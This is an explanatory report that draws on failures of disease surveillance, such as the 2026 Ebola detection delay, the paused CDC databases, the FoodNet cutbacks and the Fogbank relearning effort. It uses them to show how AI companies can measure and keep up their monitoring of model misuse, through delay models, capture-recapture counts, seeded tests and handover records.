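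- An aid worker quoted in DW's *Did US aid cuts worsen Ebola outbreak in Central Africa?* (2026), Julie Drouet, added that the first death happened in the community and not in a clinic.

The US State Department told NPR that it was false to claim the USAID reform had harmed its ability to respond to Ebola, and that moving the agency's health work into a State Department bureau had made it more effective. The statement is about response and offers no evidence either way about detection.

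If the virus emerged on February 19, about 75 days passed before the WHO heard of the deaths, and ten more before the declaration. The unsuitable test and the distance to Kinshasa mostly affected the end of this period. Even if testing began in late April, as NPR reported, they account for three weeks at most, or about a quarter of the delay. For the rest of the time, people were dying and nobody in authority suspected Ebola. Trained health workers and aid staff might have raised the alarm sooner, so the cuts, including the loss of local staff, would have done the most damage at this stage. But detection has often failed at this stage without any cuts.

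The best evidence against blaming the cuts comes from Matson and colleagues, who found that the average delay in detecting Ebola outbreaks had hardly changed in 40 years. The delay was 86 days in West Africa and 92 days in eastern Congo in 2018, when USAID was a large donor and the country had more experience of Ebola than any other. Uganda took about six weeks to find an outbreak of another Ebola species in 2022, according to *The geography of waiting*. A delay of three months is therefore long but not unprecedented. Long delays are not inevitable in Congo, however, since three outbreaks elsewhere in the country between 2014 and 2018 were found within 29 to 45 days.

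### What a comparison without a control can show

ISGlobal's researchers compare four outbreaks: Isiro in Congo in 2012, West Africa from 2014, eastern Congo from 2018, and 2026. They call the 2012 and 2026 outbreaks "the closest thing to a controlled experiment" that epidemic history tends to produce, because the country and the virus were the same. In 2012 a CDC field laboratory reached Isiro within days of the first report, and the outbreak ended at 59 cases by their count. In 2026 much of the American support had gone, and the virus spread undetected for months.

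However, much besides the aid had changed, so this was not a controlled experiment. The 2026 outbreak began in a mining area with heavy traffic and a worsening war, and the standard test could not detect the virus. The answer also depends on which earlier outbreak is used for comparison. The aid looks decisive when 2026 is compared with 2012, but it seems to have made no difference to detection when 2026 is compared with 2018, when an outbreak in the same provinces had a delay of 92 days with the aid in place. With one outbreak on each side, nobody can say which comparison is right. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues concede that timing does not prove cause, and Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official and fierce critic of the cuts, told NPR it was hard to say for certain that the cuts had delayed the reporting.

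The comparison shows that the cuts are a plausible cause, that long delays also happen without cuts, and that health workers can contain this virus when they find it early. It cannot show how many of the 85 or more days the cuts added. Researchers could estimate that by comparing the number of days from the first suspicious death to the first report in the two Ituri health zones where the International Rescue Committee stayed and the three it left. The virus, the tests and the war would be much the same in both groups, though the charity probably did not choose at random which zones to leave.

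### Signals that nobody followed up

In *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) report four warnings that had reached the public before the declaration. They found them in the files of BEACON, a Boston University programme they run that collects reports of disease from local media and health agencies.

On March 9 Congo's health ministry acknowledged a suspected Ebola case in Beni, in North Kivu province, but it never published the laboratory results. On March 10 BEACON asked for information about a patient in Kasaï province who had died after vomiting blood, and later heard unofficially that the Ebola test was negative. On March 30 an unexplained illness appeared in Burundi near the Congolese border. Of the 35 people affected, five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing. On April 22 the WHO announced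 three suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever in South Sudan, where the first tests were also negative. As far as the public record shows, nobody established the cause of any of these illnesses.

Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that these patients had Bundibugyo virus, and Kasaï is a long way from Ituri. They note that the region often has clusters of undiagnosed illness, so an official who had chased every such report would have spent much time on false leads. None of the four signals came from Mongbwalu, so a system built to catch early rumours seems to have missed the place that mattered most. The study is better evidence about follow-up than about prediction. If the Beni sample was run on a test made for the Zaire species, a negative result would have meant little, and the wrong test would account for more of the delay than just the last three weeks.

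Nuzzo (2026) concludes more broadly in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that countries should prepare tests for whole families of viruses instead of one pathogen at a time. Monitoring teams at AI companies can take a similar approach by using classifiers that look for kinds of behaviour as well as known indicators. They can also keep unexplained accounts that match no known indicator on file and check them again whenever new indicators arrive. Rechecking takes very little work for a company with searchable logs, whereas a health ministry would have to find the patient again.

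### A simple model of the delay

Suppose three detection channels (a company's own checks, government tips and other companies) each have a fixed chance per day of finding a misuse campaign. A channel with a 1 in 60 chance per day would take 60 days on average if it worked alone. If the channels work independently, the mean delay is 1 divided by the sum of their daily rates.

In this invented example, the company's own checks find a campaign at a rate of 1/60 a day, government tips at 1/90 and other companies at 1/180. The rates add up to 6/180, or 1/30, so the mean delay before a campaign is found is 30 days. Without the tips, the total falls to 4/180 and the mean delay rises to 45 days. Losing the tips makes the average campaign last 50% longer, even though they were slower than the company's own checks.

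A company can estimate its real rates from its own records by dividing the number of cases each channel found first by the total number of days that all its cases ran undetected. Suppose it had twelve cases that ran for 360 days in total, and its own checks found six, tips found four and other companies found two. That gives the rates above. If a partner's tips found a share *s* of all cases first, losing them multiplies the mean delay by 1/(1 − *s*). Here *s* is one third, so the multiplier is 1.5. With only twelve cases, though, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nearly two thirds, so the mean delay might rise by as little as a tenth or almost triple.

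Delay matters more when the threat grows. Suppose a campaign grows at a constant rate *r*, as an outbreak does at first, and *L* is the sum of the detection rates. After *t* days the campaign has grown by a factor of e^(*rt*), while the chance that it is still hidden has shrunk to e^(−*Lt*). Averaged over all possible discovery dates, its size at discovery is *L*/(*L* − *r*) times its starting size, provided that *L* is larger than *r*. If *r* is larger, the average is infinite, because campaigns grow faster than their chance of staying hidden shrinks, and the few that stay hidden longest become large enough to dominate the average.

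| Invented example | With tips | Without tips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 30 days | 45 days |
| Mean size at discovery, doubling every 60 days | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| Mean size at discovery, doubling every 30 days | 3.26 | No finite value |
| Median size at discovery, doubling every 30 days | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Chance of hundredfold growth before discovery, doubling every 30 days | 1 in 770 | 1 in 84 |

The tipping point comes when the mean delay exceeds about 1.44 doubling times. For a campaign that doubles every 30 days, that is 43 days, which lies between the two delays in the example. After the partner left, the median campaign would be only about a third larger, but the chance of a disaster would have risen ninefold. A manager who looked only at the typical case might conclude that the tips had not been needed.

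No campaign grows forever. If growth stops at a thousand times the starting size, the mean in the 30-day case rises from 3.2 to 8.9. That is a more sensible planning figure than infinity, but it depends heavily on the assumed ceiling.

### Where the model goes wrong

The invented example has outsiders finding half of all cases, which is close to the share for computer intrusions. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reports in *M-Trends 2025* that 57 per cent of the victims whose cases it investigated in 2024 first learned of the intrusion from outside. Third parties such as the police or a security company notified 43 per cent of victims, and the attackers notified 14 per cent, usually with a ransom note. If all the third parties stopped notifying victims, the mean delay would be about 1.75 times as long, according to the shortcut. Government tips are only part of that 43 per cent,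 so losing them alone would lengthen the delay by less. The figures also cover only victims who hired Mandiant.

The same figures show a fault in the model. If each channel had a constant rate that was the same for every threat, the average delay would not depend on which channel made the discovery. Mandiant found a median delay of 10 days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 26 days when a third party told them. Similarly, in *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, outbreaks detected through informal notifications seemed to have the longest delays, though the sample was only 15. This is probably because threats differ, and outsiders tend to find the ones that the usual checks miss.

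That makes the shortcut too optimistic. In another invented case, half of all campaigns are noisy, and the company's own checks find them in 10 days on average. The other half are quiet. The company's checks alone would find these in 200 days on average and government tips alone in 50, while the two together find them in 40. The mean delay over all campaigns is 25 days, and tips open 40 per cent of cases. The shortcut gives a delay of about 42 days without the tips. The actual mean would be 105 days, because the quiet campaigns would then take 200 days to find. A company should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of threat, even if that leaves it with only a few cases of each.

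It is also doubtful that the detection channels are independent. In Ituri, a doctor, an aid worker and an official would all have sent samples to the same laboratory, which used an unsuitable test. AI companies that share one list of indicators have the same weakness. A partner's departure can also slow the remaining channels. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, will fall behind without the NNSA's updates. If the company's own detection rate in the first example dropped from 1/60 to 1/90 per day after the tips stopped, the mean delay would be 60 days instead of 45.

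Other errors make the estimate too high. A campaign often becomes easier to spot as it grows, and the espionage group of September 2025 was detected because of its volume of requests. If detection speeds up with size, fewer campaigns become extremely large, so the infinite mean applies only to an attacker who grows fast without becoming easier to spot. Staff may also check more carefully once they know that nobody else is watching. But attackers adapt too, which can lower detection rates again.

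The growth rate is hard to measure even after discovery. Akem and Oben calculated that confirmed Ebola cases doubled every 3.4 days in the second half of May, but they warn that the figure partly reflects how quickly laboratories were processing samples. A company that has just found a scam network will also see its count of known accounts jump, because its investigators are finding old ones.

There is too little public data on AI misuse to fill in the model. The WhatsApp lead on the Cambodian scam operation shows that tips can start investigations, but it is one case, and the tip came from a company rather than a government. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but not how many bans began with outside information. A company can easily collect the missing data by recording, for every closed case, the date of the first malicious conversation, the date of discovery and the channel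 that found it. It can also record whether its own classifiers had already flagged an account when a tip arrived. Losing a partner whose tips mostly name accounts already under review would matter much less than the partner's share of cases suggests.

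## Telling a fall in threats from a fall in detection

A company can measure detection delay only for the misuse campaigns that somebody eventually finds. When monitoring weakens, more campaigns go undetected, so the number of reported cases drops and misuse appears to have fallen.

Suppose a company finds 60 misuse campaigns in one year and 45 in the next, after a government partner has left. Misuse may have fallen by a quarter. Or there may have been 120 campaigns each year, of which the company caught half in the first year and three eighths in the second. The counts fit both explanations, but a manager who has just lost a partner would much rather believe that misuse fell. American disease surveillance had this problem in 2025, when some counts stopped and others narrowed in scope.

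### Databases that stopped without notice

In January 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a study of the CDC's public databases. According to AJMC's *Unexplained Pauses Hit Nearly Half of Monthly-Updated CDC Databases, Raising Transparency Concerns* (2026), the researchers reviewed all 1,359 databases in the agency's catalogue on October 28, 2025, and kept the 82 that the CDC had been updating at least monthly. They counted a database as paused if a scheduled update was more than 30 days late without explanation.

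By that test, 38 of the 82 had paused, 34 of them for six months or more. When the researchers checked again on December 2, one had resumed. Janet Freilich, a law professor and co-author of the study, later said that others had resumed too, according to Scientific American's *A 'shadow CDC' is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*.

Of the 38 paused databases, 33 concerned vaccination, mostly against influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a respiratory virus. None of the 44 current databases did, so every frequently updated vaccination database had stopped, compared with five of the other 49. A general staff shortage probably would not have produced that split by itself, although vaccination data need unusually close coordination between federal agencies, states and health care providers.

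The researchers could not establish why any particular database paused. Most pauses began in March and April 2025, when the CDC was losing staff and had orders to cut spending by about 35 per cent. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had recently become health secretary. His department told Scientific American that such changes reflected routine data management, not political direction. In an editorial published with the study, Jeanne Marrazzo, who heads the Infectious Diseases Society of America, blamed, perhaps rightly, the administration's "antivaccine stance", as quoted in HealthDay's *Breakdown In Federal Health Tracking Leaves U.S. Vulnerable To Outbreaks, Pandemics* (2026).

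All 38 databases stayed online, so a visitor who did not check the dates would have noticed nothing wrong. The overall share of 46 per cent also doesn't show how uneven the damage was. Similarly, an AI company's total of banned accounts could hold steady even if the company had stopped detecting one kind of misuse entirely.

### FoodNet and the broken series

FoodNet tracks trends in infections commonly spread by food. The CDC runs it with two other federal agencies and ten state health departments, and it covers about 54 million people, or 16 per cent of the US population. Most surveillance systems rely on the reports they receive, but FoodNet's staff contact more than 700 clinical laboratories and audit them to make sure that every diagnosed infection is counted. A fall in a FoodNet figure is therefore unlikely to be the result of incomplete reporting.

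On July 1, 2025, the CDC made reporting optional for six of the eight pathogens FoodNet tracked, keeping it compulsory only for *Salmonella* and the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin. The CDC's *About FoodNet* says that other systems now cover the same infections and that a narrower remit lets staff concentrate on core work. Money probably mattered too. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), FoodNet's funding has stayed at $5 to $6 million a year for the past decade, while salaries and laboratory costs rose. In that case, the CDC was fitting the work to the budget, which is defensible if the remaining counts stay reliable.

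But the other systems count differently, so nobody can simply continue the old series with their figures. *Researchers find little if any progress toward reducing foodborne illness* (Beach, 2026) reports on a federal study that measured progress on four pathogens, mainly with FoodNet data. *Campylobacter* infections had risen from 16.2 per 100,000 people in 2016–2018 to 20.6 in 2023, and the country had met none of the four national targets for 2030. Tracking is now optional for two of the four pathogens, *Campylobacter* and *Listeria*. If either rate is lower in 2026, it will be hard to tell whether food became safer or the counting got worse.

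FoodNet's use of rates gives some protection, because a state that leaves takes its population out of the calculation along with its cases, so the rate doesn't collapse. However, the remaining states are a different mix, which can change the rate, and a state that kept reporting but stopped auditing its laboratories would lower the rate without leaving a visible gap in the data. CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reported that Minnesota and Maryland would keep tracking all eight pathogens, while Colorado might have to cut back.

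A record outbreak of *Cyclospora*, an intestinal parasite that FoodNet had tracked since 1997, followed within a year. From May to August 2026, the CDC received reports of 19,595 confirmed domestic cases, compared with 1,180 in the same months of 2025, according to *Experts Set Record Straight on FoodNet, CDC Cuts* (Henderson, 2026). Several Democratic politicians blamed the FoodNet decision. The experts interviewed for the fact-check *Democrats Overstate Role of Monitoring Program Change in Parasitic Outbreak* mostly disagreed, because FoodNet was never meant to detect outbreaks and none of its ten states was in the main Midwestern cluster.

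Other cuts may have done more harm. The food microbiologist Lee-Ann Jaykus told Think Global Health that they had probably delayed the discovery and so kept contaminated food on sale longer. OPB's *Record cyclosporiasis outbreak tests the response of a 'weakened' health system* (2026) reports that Kentucky estimated it had lost 30 to 50 per cent of its food safety staff, though Ohio said staffing cuts had not affected its response. None of these accounts includes a figure for the delay.

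FoodNet's absence matters more for the years around the outbreak than for the outbreak itself. *Cyclospora* cases had been rising for a long time, partly because laboratory tests had become easier. Barbara Kowalcyk, who directs a food safety institute at George Washington University, said FoodNet might have helped to separate better testing from a real increase. That help would be essential for interpreting a 20 per cent rise, though not for seeing that a sixteenfold jump is real. AI companies face the same difficulty whenever they improve a classifier, because they will then report more misuse even if their users' behaviour has not changed.

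### Publish how much was examined

The easiest safeguard is to publish how much was examined alongside how much was found. Suppose laboratories run 1,000 tests one week and find 100 infections, then run 500 tests the next week and find 80. Detected infections fell by a fifth, but the share of positive tests rose from 10 to 16 per cent, so the disease is probably spreading.

In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Public Health Preparedness*, with suggestions from 18 experts on disease surveillance. One was to collect negative as well as positive test results for the groups most at risk. Some American systems already collect both kinds of result. Laboratories in the CDC's network for respiratory and intestinal viruses report each week how many tests they ran and how many were positive.

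The experts also described ways detection can fall without a budget cut. States report data to the CDC voluntarily, and inconsistent reporting can leave the national picture incomplete. During recent outbreaks, people became less willing to get tested or report an infection, which lowers the case count but not the number of infections. The experts met in April and May 2025, before the FoodNet change, and GAO did not evaluate how complete any of the systems were, so the experts' list can help locate gaps but doesn't measure their size.

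For an AI company, "how much was examined" covers the share of traffic that the classifiers read, the number of flags they raised, and the number of flagged accounts that investigators opened. Suppose the investigators in the invented example opened 8,000 accounts in the first year and found 60 campaigns, then opened 6,000 in the second and found 45. The rate is 0.75 per cent in both years, so most of the drop in campaigns probably came from the smaller workload. Some of it may have another cause, because investigators open the most suspicious accounts first, and skipping the least suspicious quarter should lose them less than a quarter of the cases.

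AI companies' threat reports rarely allow even this calculation, because they are collections of cases. To interpret a change in Anthropic's figure of 832 cyber bans a year, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the company investigated each year. Anthropic has not said what share of Claude's traffic its nuclear classifier scans either.

A report that omits a whole subject is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas, but not nuclear weapons. The company may have looked and found nothing, found something too minor or too sensitive to publish, or looked less than before. The *Annals* researchers proposed that each database show whether it is current and, if not, the reason and the conditions for resuming. Threat reports could easily do the same in one line per area, with the date of the last review. Since CAISI's public reports stopped, outsiders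 have few other signs of who is still testing American models, and for what.

Companies can object that publishing such figures helps attackers, for example by revealing that a classifier scans only a tenth of the traffic. Rounded annual totals would reveal very little, and an auditor could see the exact figures.

### Plant known cases

Workload figures show that people are looking for threats, but not whether they can detect them. In a seeded test, staff plant a known case in the normal flow of work to check whether the system catches it. If someone had sent a blind sample of Bundibugyo virus to the laboratory in Ituri before the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the negative result would have shown that its test was unsuitable.

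Such tests are easy to cut because they never find a real patient. After staff cuts in April 2025, the Food and Drug Administration suspended its network of food-testing laboratories until at least the end of September. This also paused planned quality control work on detecting *Cyclospora* in spinach, the year before the parasite appeared in lettuce. Reporters have not been able to establish whether that work resumed.

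A seeded test at an AI company would use accounts that behave like a misuser's over several days, splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces as the September 2025 espionage group did. The investigators must not know which accounts are seeds. One person outside the team should hold the list, to stop seeds from being reported to the police and to keep them out of the published totals.

Investigators then use the share of seeds they caught to correct their count of real campaigns. If they catch 20 of 40 seeds and 60 real campaigns in the first year, that suggests a true total of 120. If they catch 15 of 40 seeds and 45 real campaigns in the second year, the estimate is again 120, so the apparent improvement disappears. Forty seeds are too few to be sure, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. A company that wanted an 80 per cent chance of noticing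 the decline in detection would need roughly 240 seeds a year. Automation makes that feasible for simple scams, but a company may manage only a dozen seeds for elaborate intrusions.

The correction also assumes that seeds are as hard to catch as real campaigns. They are probably easier to catch, as red-teamers' prompts are, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. Before a partner leaves, a company should ask it for a stock of good seeds. The company can also make seeds by rebuilding campaigns from other companies' threat reports.

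Anthropic has come closest to publishing a result of this kind, but its nuclear classifier's score of 94.8 per cent comes from single synthetic prompts, so it is not an estimate of how often a real account would get past the classifier, the reviewer and the decision to ban. Anthropic also has not said how many of its own red-teamers the classifier missed in live use.

### Compare two detection channels

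Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists apply the same method, capture-recapture, to lists of patients. It requires two independent detection channels but no planted cases.

Take a year in which the company's own checks find 60 campaigns, a government partner finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The company caught 20 of the partner's 40, or half. If it also catches half of everything else, its 60 campaigns are half of the total, which is therefore 120:

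60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two channels together found 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different campaigns, so both missed about 40 of an estimated 120. With numbers this small, the plausible total runs from roughly 100 to 160. With a tenth as many cases, the estimate becomes a guess. If the channels found 6 and 4 campaigns, the estimated total would be 12 with two in common and 24 with one in common.

When the partner leaves, the company loses the partner's 20 extra finds, which it will notice. It also loses the comparison it used to estimate that its own checks caught half of all campaigns. Next year it finds 45 campaigns and has nothing to compare them with. If it still assumes that it catches half, it will estimate a total of 90 and report that misuse has fallen by a quarter, even if 120 campaigns ran again and its checks caught a smaller share of them.

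The calculation assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that a campaign found by one is as likely as any other to appear on the second list. If this assumption fails, the estimate is biased in a known direction.

- Some campaigns are conspicuous and both channels find them. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme, 80 further campaigns might be so discreet that neither channel could ever find them. The lists would still read 60, 40 and 20, and the estimate would still be 120, when the truth was 200.
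- The channels may specialise, with the company noticing high volumes of requests and the government following spies through its own sources. The overlap is then too small and the estimate too high. With 10 campaigns in common instead of 20, the formula gives 240.
- If the company refers its cases to the partner, they can end up on the partner's list and inflate the overlap. Only cases that each side found without the other's help should count.

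Epidemiologists usually worry most that the estimate is too low, so they treat it as a minimum. That is sensible for AI misuse too, although Mandiant's intrusion figures suggested that outsiders tend to find what a victim's own checks miss, which would make the estimate too high. A third channel helps because each pair of channels then gives its own estimate, and wide disagreement between those estimates suggests that the channels are not independent. A company that goes from three channels to two can still calculate a total but can no longer make this comparison.

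Government partners have little reason to send tips about accounts they know a company has already closed, and a list of only new cases can't show how many accounts both sides found. To measure that overlap, the partner would have to compare its whole list with the company's. They could do this with scrambled account identifiers, without discussing individual cases. The overlap can't be estimated from the public threat reports. For example, it is unclear from OpenAI's account of the Cambodian scam operation whether the company's own systems had already flagged any of the accounts. If that information were available for every case over a year, the overlap could be counted.

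Other AI companies are a poor independent check because they share indicators with each other, even though they are the obvious replacement for a lost government channel. Victims' complaints and bank reports are cruder but more independent.

### Scores on paper

An organisation without such measurements may fall back on listing what it has, such as a team, a plan or a laboratory. The best-known attempt to score countries mostly in this way is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security first published in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It ranked the United States first of 195 countries, with 83.5 points out of 100, but the United States went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

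One bad prediction proves little, so researchers tested the index's whole ranking. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, found no correlation between a country's score and either how quickly it detected COVID-19 or its deaths from the disease. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (2020), by Aitken and colleagues, found that countries with higher scores reported a greater burden of disease, the opposite of what the index should predict.

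Much of the backwards result comes from differences in counting. A country with many laboratories and a reliable register of deaths finds more of its cases, and such countries also tend to have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both in *BMJ Global Health*, using excess deaths, which are deaths above the normal number whatever the recorded cause. They found that better-prepared countries had lower mortality. Several of these researchers, including Jennifer Nuzzo, had worked on the index. A study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) also corrected for unreported infections. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections, but trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. The evidence that the index predicts anything is mixed, but the claim that preparation made things worse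 seems to result from differences in how fully countries counted.

Its makers defend the index as a measure of capacities, which leaders may fail to use. They can also point out that the 2019 edition ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, which gave some warning to anyone who looked beyond the overall ranking.

The pledges that six AI companies made to the White House task force in December 2026 are also about capacities. An auditor who only confirms that a monitoring team exists will repeat the mistake of 2019. The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, so they can still write seeded tests and access to the overlap counts into the contracts.

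## Keeping knowledge when staff and programmes go

A monitoring team can keep its name and budget while losing most of what it knew. Institutional memory is what an organisation knows through its staff, records and contacts, and it comes in at least five kinds. The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Kind of memory | How fast it goes | Whether anyone can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Written records, such as case files and test results | They last for decades, but access can end in a day | Yes, at almost no cost, unless they are classified |
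| Long data series | The series breaks at the first missed count | The past figures, yes; nobody can go back and count the missing months |
| Skills never written down | They leave with the person, and grow rusty within months in those who stay but stop practising | Partly, by working beside the person |
| Personal contacts | The phone number survives, but the trust fades over a year or two | The name, yes; trust needs an introduction |
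| Security clearances | Access ends on the last day of the job | No; a new holder needs a fresh investigation, which usually takes months |

Records are the easiest to save, but someone still has to know where to find them. The roughly 600 CDC employees who lost their jobs in October 2025 included staff of the agency's library (Michigan Public, 2025). Unwritten skills are harder to save, and economists have tried to measure how quickly they disappear.

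### How fast factories forget

Factories are good places to measure forgetting because they record the hours of work each unit takes, which normally fall as output accumulates. To allow for forgetting, economists assume that a firm's experience this month equals last month's experience multiplied by a retention rate, plus last month's output. A rate of 1 means the firm forgets nothing.

In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this formula to American shipyards of the Second World War and estimated the monthly retention rate at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have kept about 3 per cent of its experience after a year. That is hard to believe and may be wrong. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the shipyard data from the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found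 much less forgetting, possibly none.

The better evidence comes from aircraft. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's figures for all 250 of its L-1011 airliners, built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Then output fell, and the hours per plane began to rise. They were still rising when output recovered, which learning alone can't explain. Benkard estimated that the firm kept 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, or about 61 per cent over a year. At his estimated learning rate, a year without production would have raised the labour needed for the next plane by roughly 36 to 43 per cent.

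Benkard also estimated that only about 70 per cent of experience carried over from one version of the L-1011 to another, although Lockheed built both in the same plants. A government tester's knowledge of last year's AI model may likewise carry over only partly to this year's.

How much knowledge an organisation loses depends largely on who leaves. Economists whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes studied strikes at two aircraft makers, including Lockheed, during which managers took over production. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) followed individual ambulance crews in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which let them separate the effect of staff turnover from the fading of skills in people who stayed. Turnover did about twice as much damage.

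People also regain faded skills. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab report in *Physician Learning and Forgetting* that patient readmissions rose by 48 per cent in the first two months after American military surgeons returned from deployment, but that the surgeons were back to their usual standard within six months. A partner that pauses work for half a year has therefore probably lost little if it keeps the same experts, but it may have lost a lot if it replaces them, even if the programme continues throughout.

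Tasks in these trades repeat more regularly than those in misuse investigation. Misuse investigation also changes faster, which supports the view that a withdrawal does little harm. David and Brachet point out that new technology makes old experience less valuable, so losing the people who have it does less harm. Much of what an investigator knew about the evasion tricks of 2025 will be useless by 2027. This doesn't apply to knowledge of weapons physics, or of the habits of a hacking group that has been active for ten years.

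### Fogbank

The NNSA, whose experts wrote the indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier, once had to relearn how to make one of its own warhead materials. The material, code-named Fogbank, is secret and used in several American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, closed the plant in the early 1990s and later dismantled all but a small pilot plant. In 2000 the NNSA began refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried by submarines, and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

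The NNSA recognised the danger and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and meanwhile practise in the pilot plant and look into a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late. The agency moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes for a while, and it dropped the substitute because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In its own review of an earlier warhead, it had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

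In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to meet the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. It described the trouble as normal for any complex new production line and conceded only that retirements had complicated the work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's reply in full. The Center blamed bad management, not missing expertise. GAO's chronology partly supports that, since the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matches the programme's. Management wasted time, but the NNSA needed the two years only because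 it had lost knowledge of the process and had to relearn it.

Better records might not have been enough, because the retired staff had not known that a later step in their process depended on an impurity left in the material. Investigators eventually traced the faulty batches to the new purification, which removed too much of it.

The same can happen to a classifier. Its behaviour depends on details that nobody chose deliberately and that a description of it will leave out, such as how the example prompts were worded or which harmless conversations went into the training set. A company should therefore keep the old versions and their training data, so that if a new classifier goes wrong, a successor can compare it with the old ones.

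### Firing and rehiring at the CDC

The CDC lost staff and recalled some of them several times in a year. It fired staff in February 2025 and told 180 of them in March that they could return. In April the health department sent layoff notices to about 2,400 more. According to CIDRAP's *CDC reinstates hundreds of workers*, the department recalled more than 300 workplace safety staff in May and about a fifth of the 2,400 in June. By then nearly 3,000 people, almost a quarter of the agency's staff, had left, as Government Executive's *CDC has shed one-quarter of staff* (2025) reported from a staff meeting.

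In another round of layoffs in October, the CDC dismissed many of its outbreak investigators and then reinstated them (Swenson and Aleccia 2025, *Hundreds of CDC 'disease detectives' fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs*). In January 2026 about 1,000 employees of the workplace safety institute got their jobs back, nine months after more than 90 per cent of its workforce had received layoff notices (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS reverses 1,000 CDC layoffs*). The reinstatement figures count withdrawn notices, so they may include people who had found other work. In February 2026 the CDC had 26.7 per cent fewer staff than in September 2024.

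That last figure comes from the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, which also describes cases where nobody could answer questions. In April 2025, Milwaukee's health department could not reach the CDC's lead experts about contamination in schools because they had been fired. The June recall included lead scientists, so the gap may have lasted only about two months. During the Texas measles outbreak, Lubbock's public health director said the lack of CDC experts to consult had "definitely" affected the city's response. The laboratory that identifies parasitic outbreaks lost nine of its 11 staff, which the Partnership links to the longest delay in reporting *Cyclospora* cases in 15 years. The Partnership campaigns for a strong civil service, and it does not say how much of that delay it attributes to the laboratory alone.

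Congress still funds CDC work on Alzheimer's disease and drowning that lacks the staff to function, according to Honolulu Civil Beat's *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026). Heckman (2026), in *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff*, reported in October that a CDC hiring plan was nearly complete, as employees had been told since March. A company that checks only whether its partner's programme still has a budget would miss this kind of withdrawal.

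The administration argues that much of the lost work was unnecessary. A health department spokesman told Government Executive (2025) that officials were closing "wasteful and duplicative entities", and the department argued in court that the cuts were not doing states irreparable harm. Some functions can move, and little is lost by closing one of two offices that answer the same question. In *When does employee turnover matter?*, Hong (2025) found that standardised tasks and central authority softened the effect of staff turnover on computer projects at 94 federal agencies.

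But to know that, officials need a list of who else does the work, and the recalls suggest they did not have a good one. By June, the agency had withdrawn about 800 of its 2,400 April notices. A defender could argue that mistakes corrected within two months do little damage, and the surgeons' quick recovery supports that for the people who came back.

### The USAID missions

Before 2025 USAID employed more than 10,000 people, about two thirds of them abroad, and ran missions in more than 60 countries. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 per cent of its programmes. On July 1 the State Department took over what remained, and the missions closed.

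A mission's contacts depended heavily on its local employees, who could stay for decades and got to know the ministry officials, clinics and charities, while American officials moved on every few years. A dismissed health officer may still know the nurse in the next town, but nobody pays her to take the nurse's call any more, and she has nobody in Washington to pass the information on to. If the cuts did delay detection of the 2026 Ebola outbreak, as the Partnership flatly states, the loss of such contacts is the most plausible explanation.

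A transfer to another department can move contracts and files overnight, but it moves contacts only if the staff go too. AI companies can therefore judge a reorganisation by whether staff move with the work. If the administration moves senior CAISI officials to the White House, as it reportedly plans, the companies' testers could still call the people they know. The companies would lose more if an office closed and its mandate went to people they didn't know.

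### A handover procedure

It is too late to start a handover when the programme is ordered to stop. An AI company and its government partner should routinely exchange the following material, perhaps every quarter, and each should keep its own copy.

- Case files, with the reason for each decision. "Closed, harmless" is no help to a successor. "Closed, because the questions followed that morning's news from the Middle East and stopped two days later" tells her what to do in the next crisis.
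- Labelled examples, especially the borderline ones, with a note of who disagreed and why. Where privacy rules require the company to delete a user's conversation, it can keep a synthetic version.
- Every version of the indicators, with dates, what each indicator caught, and why anyone changed or dropped it. Otherwise somebody will sooner or later restore an indicator that a predecessor removed for causing false alarms.
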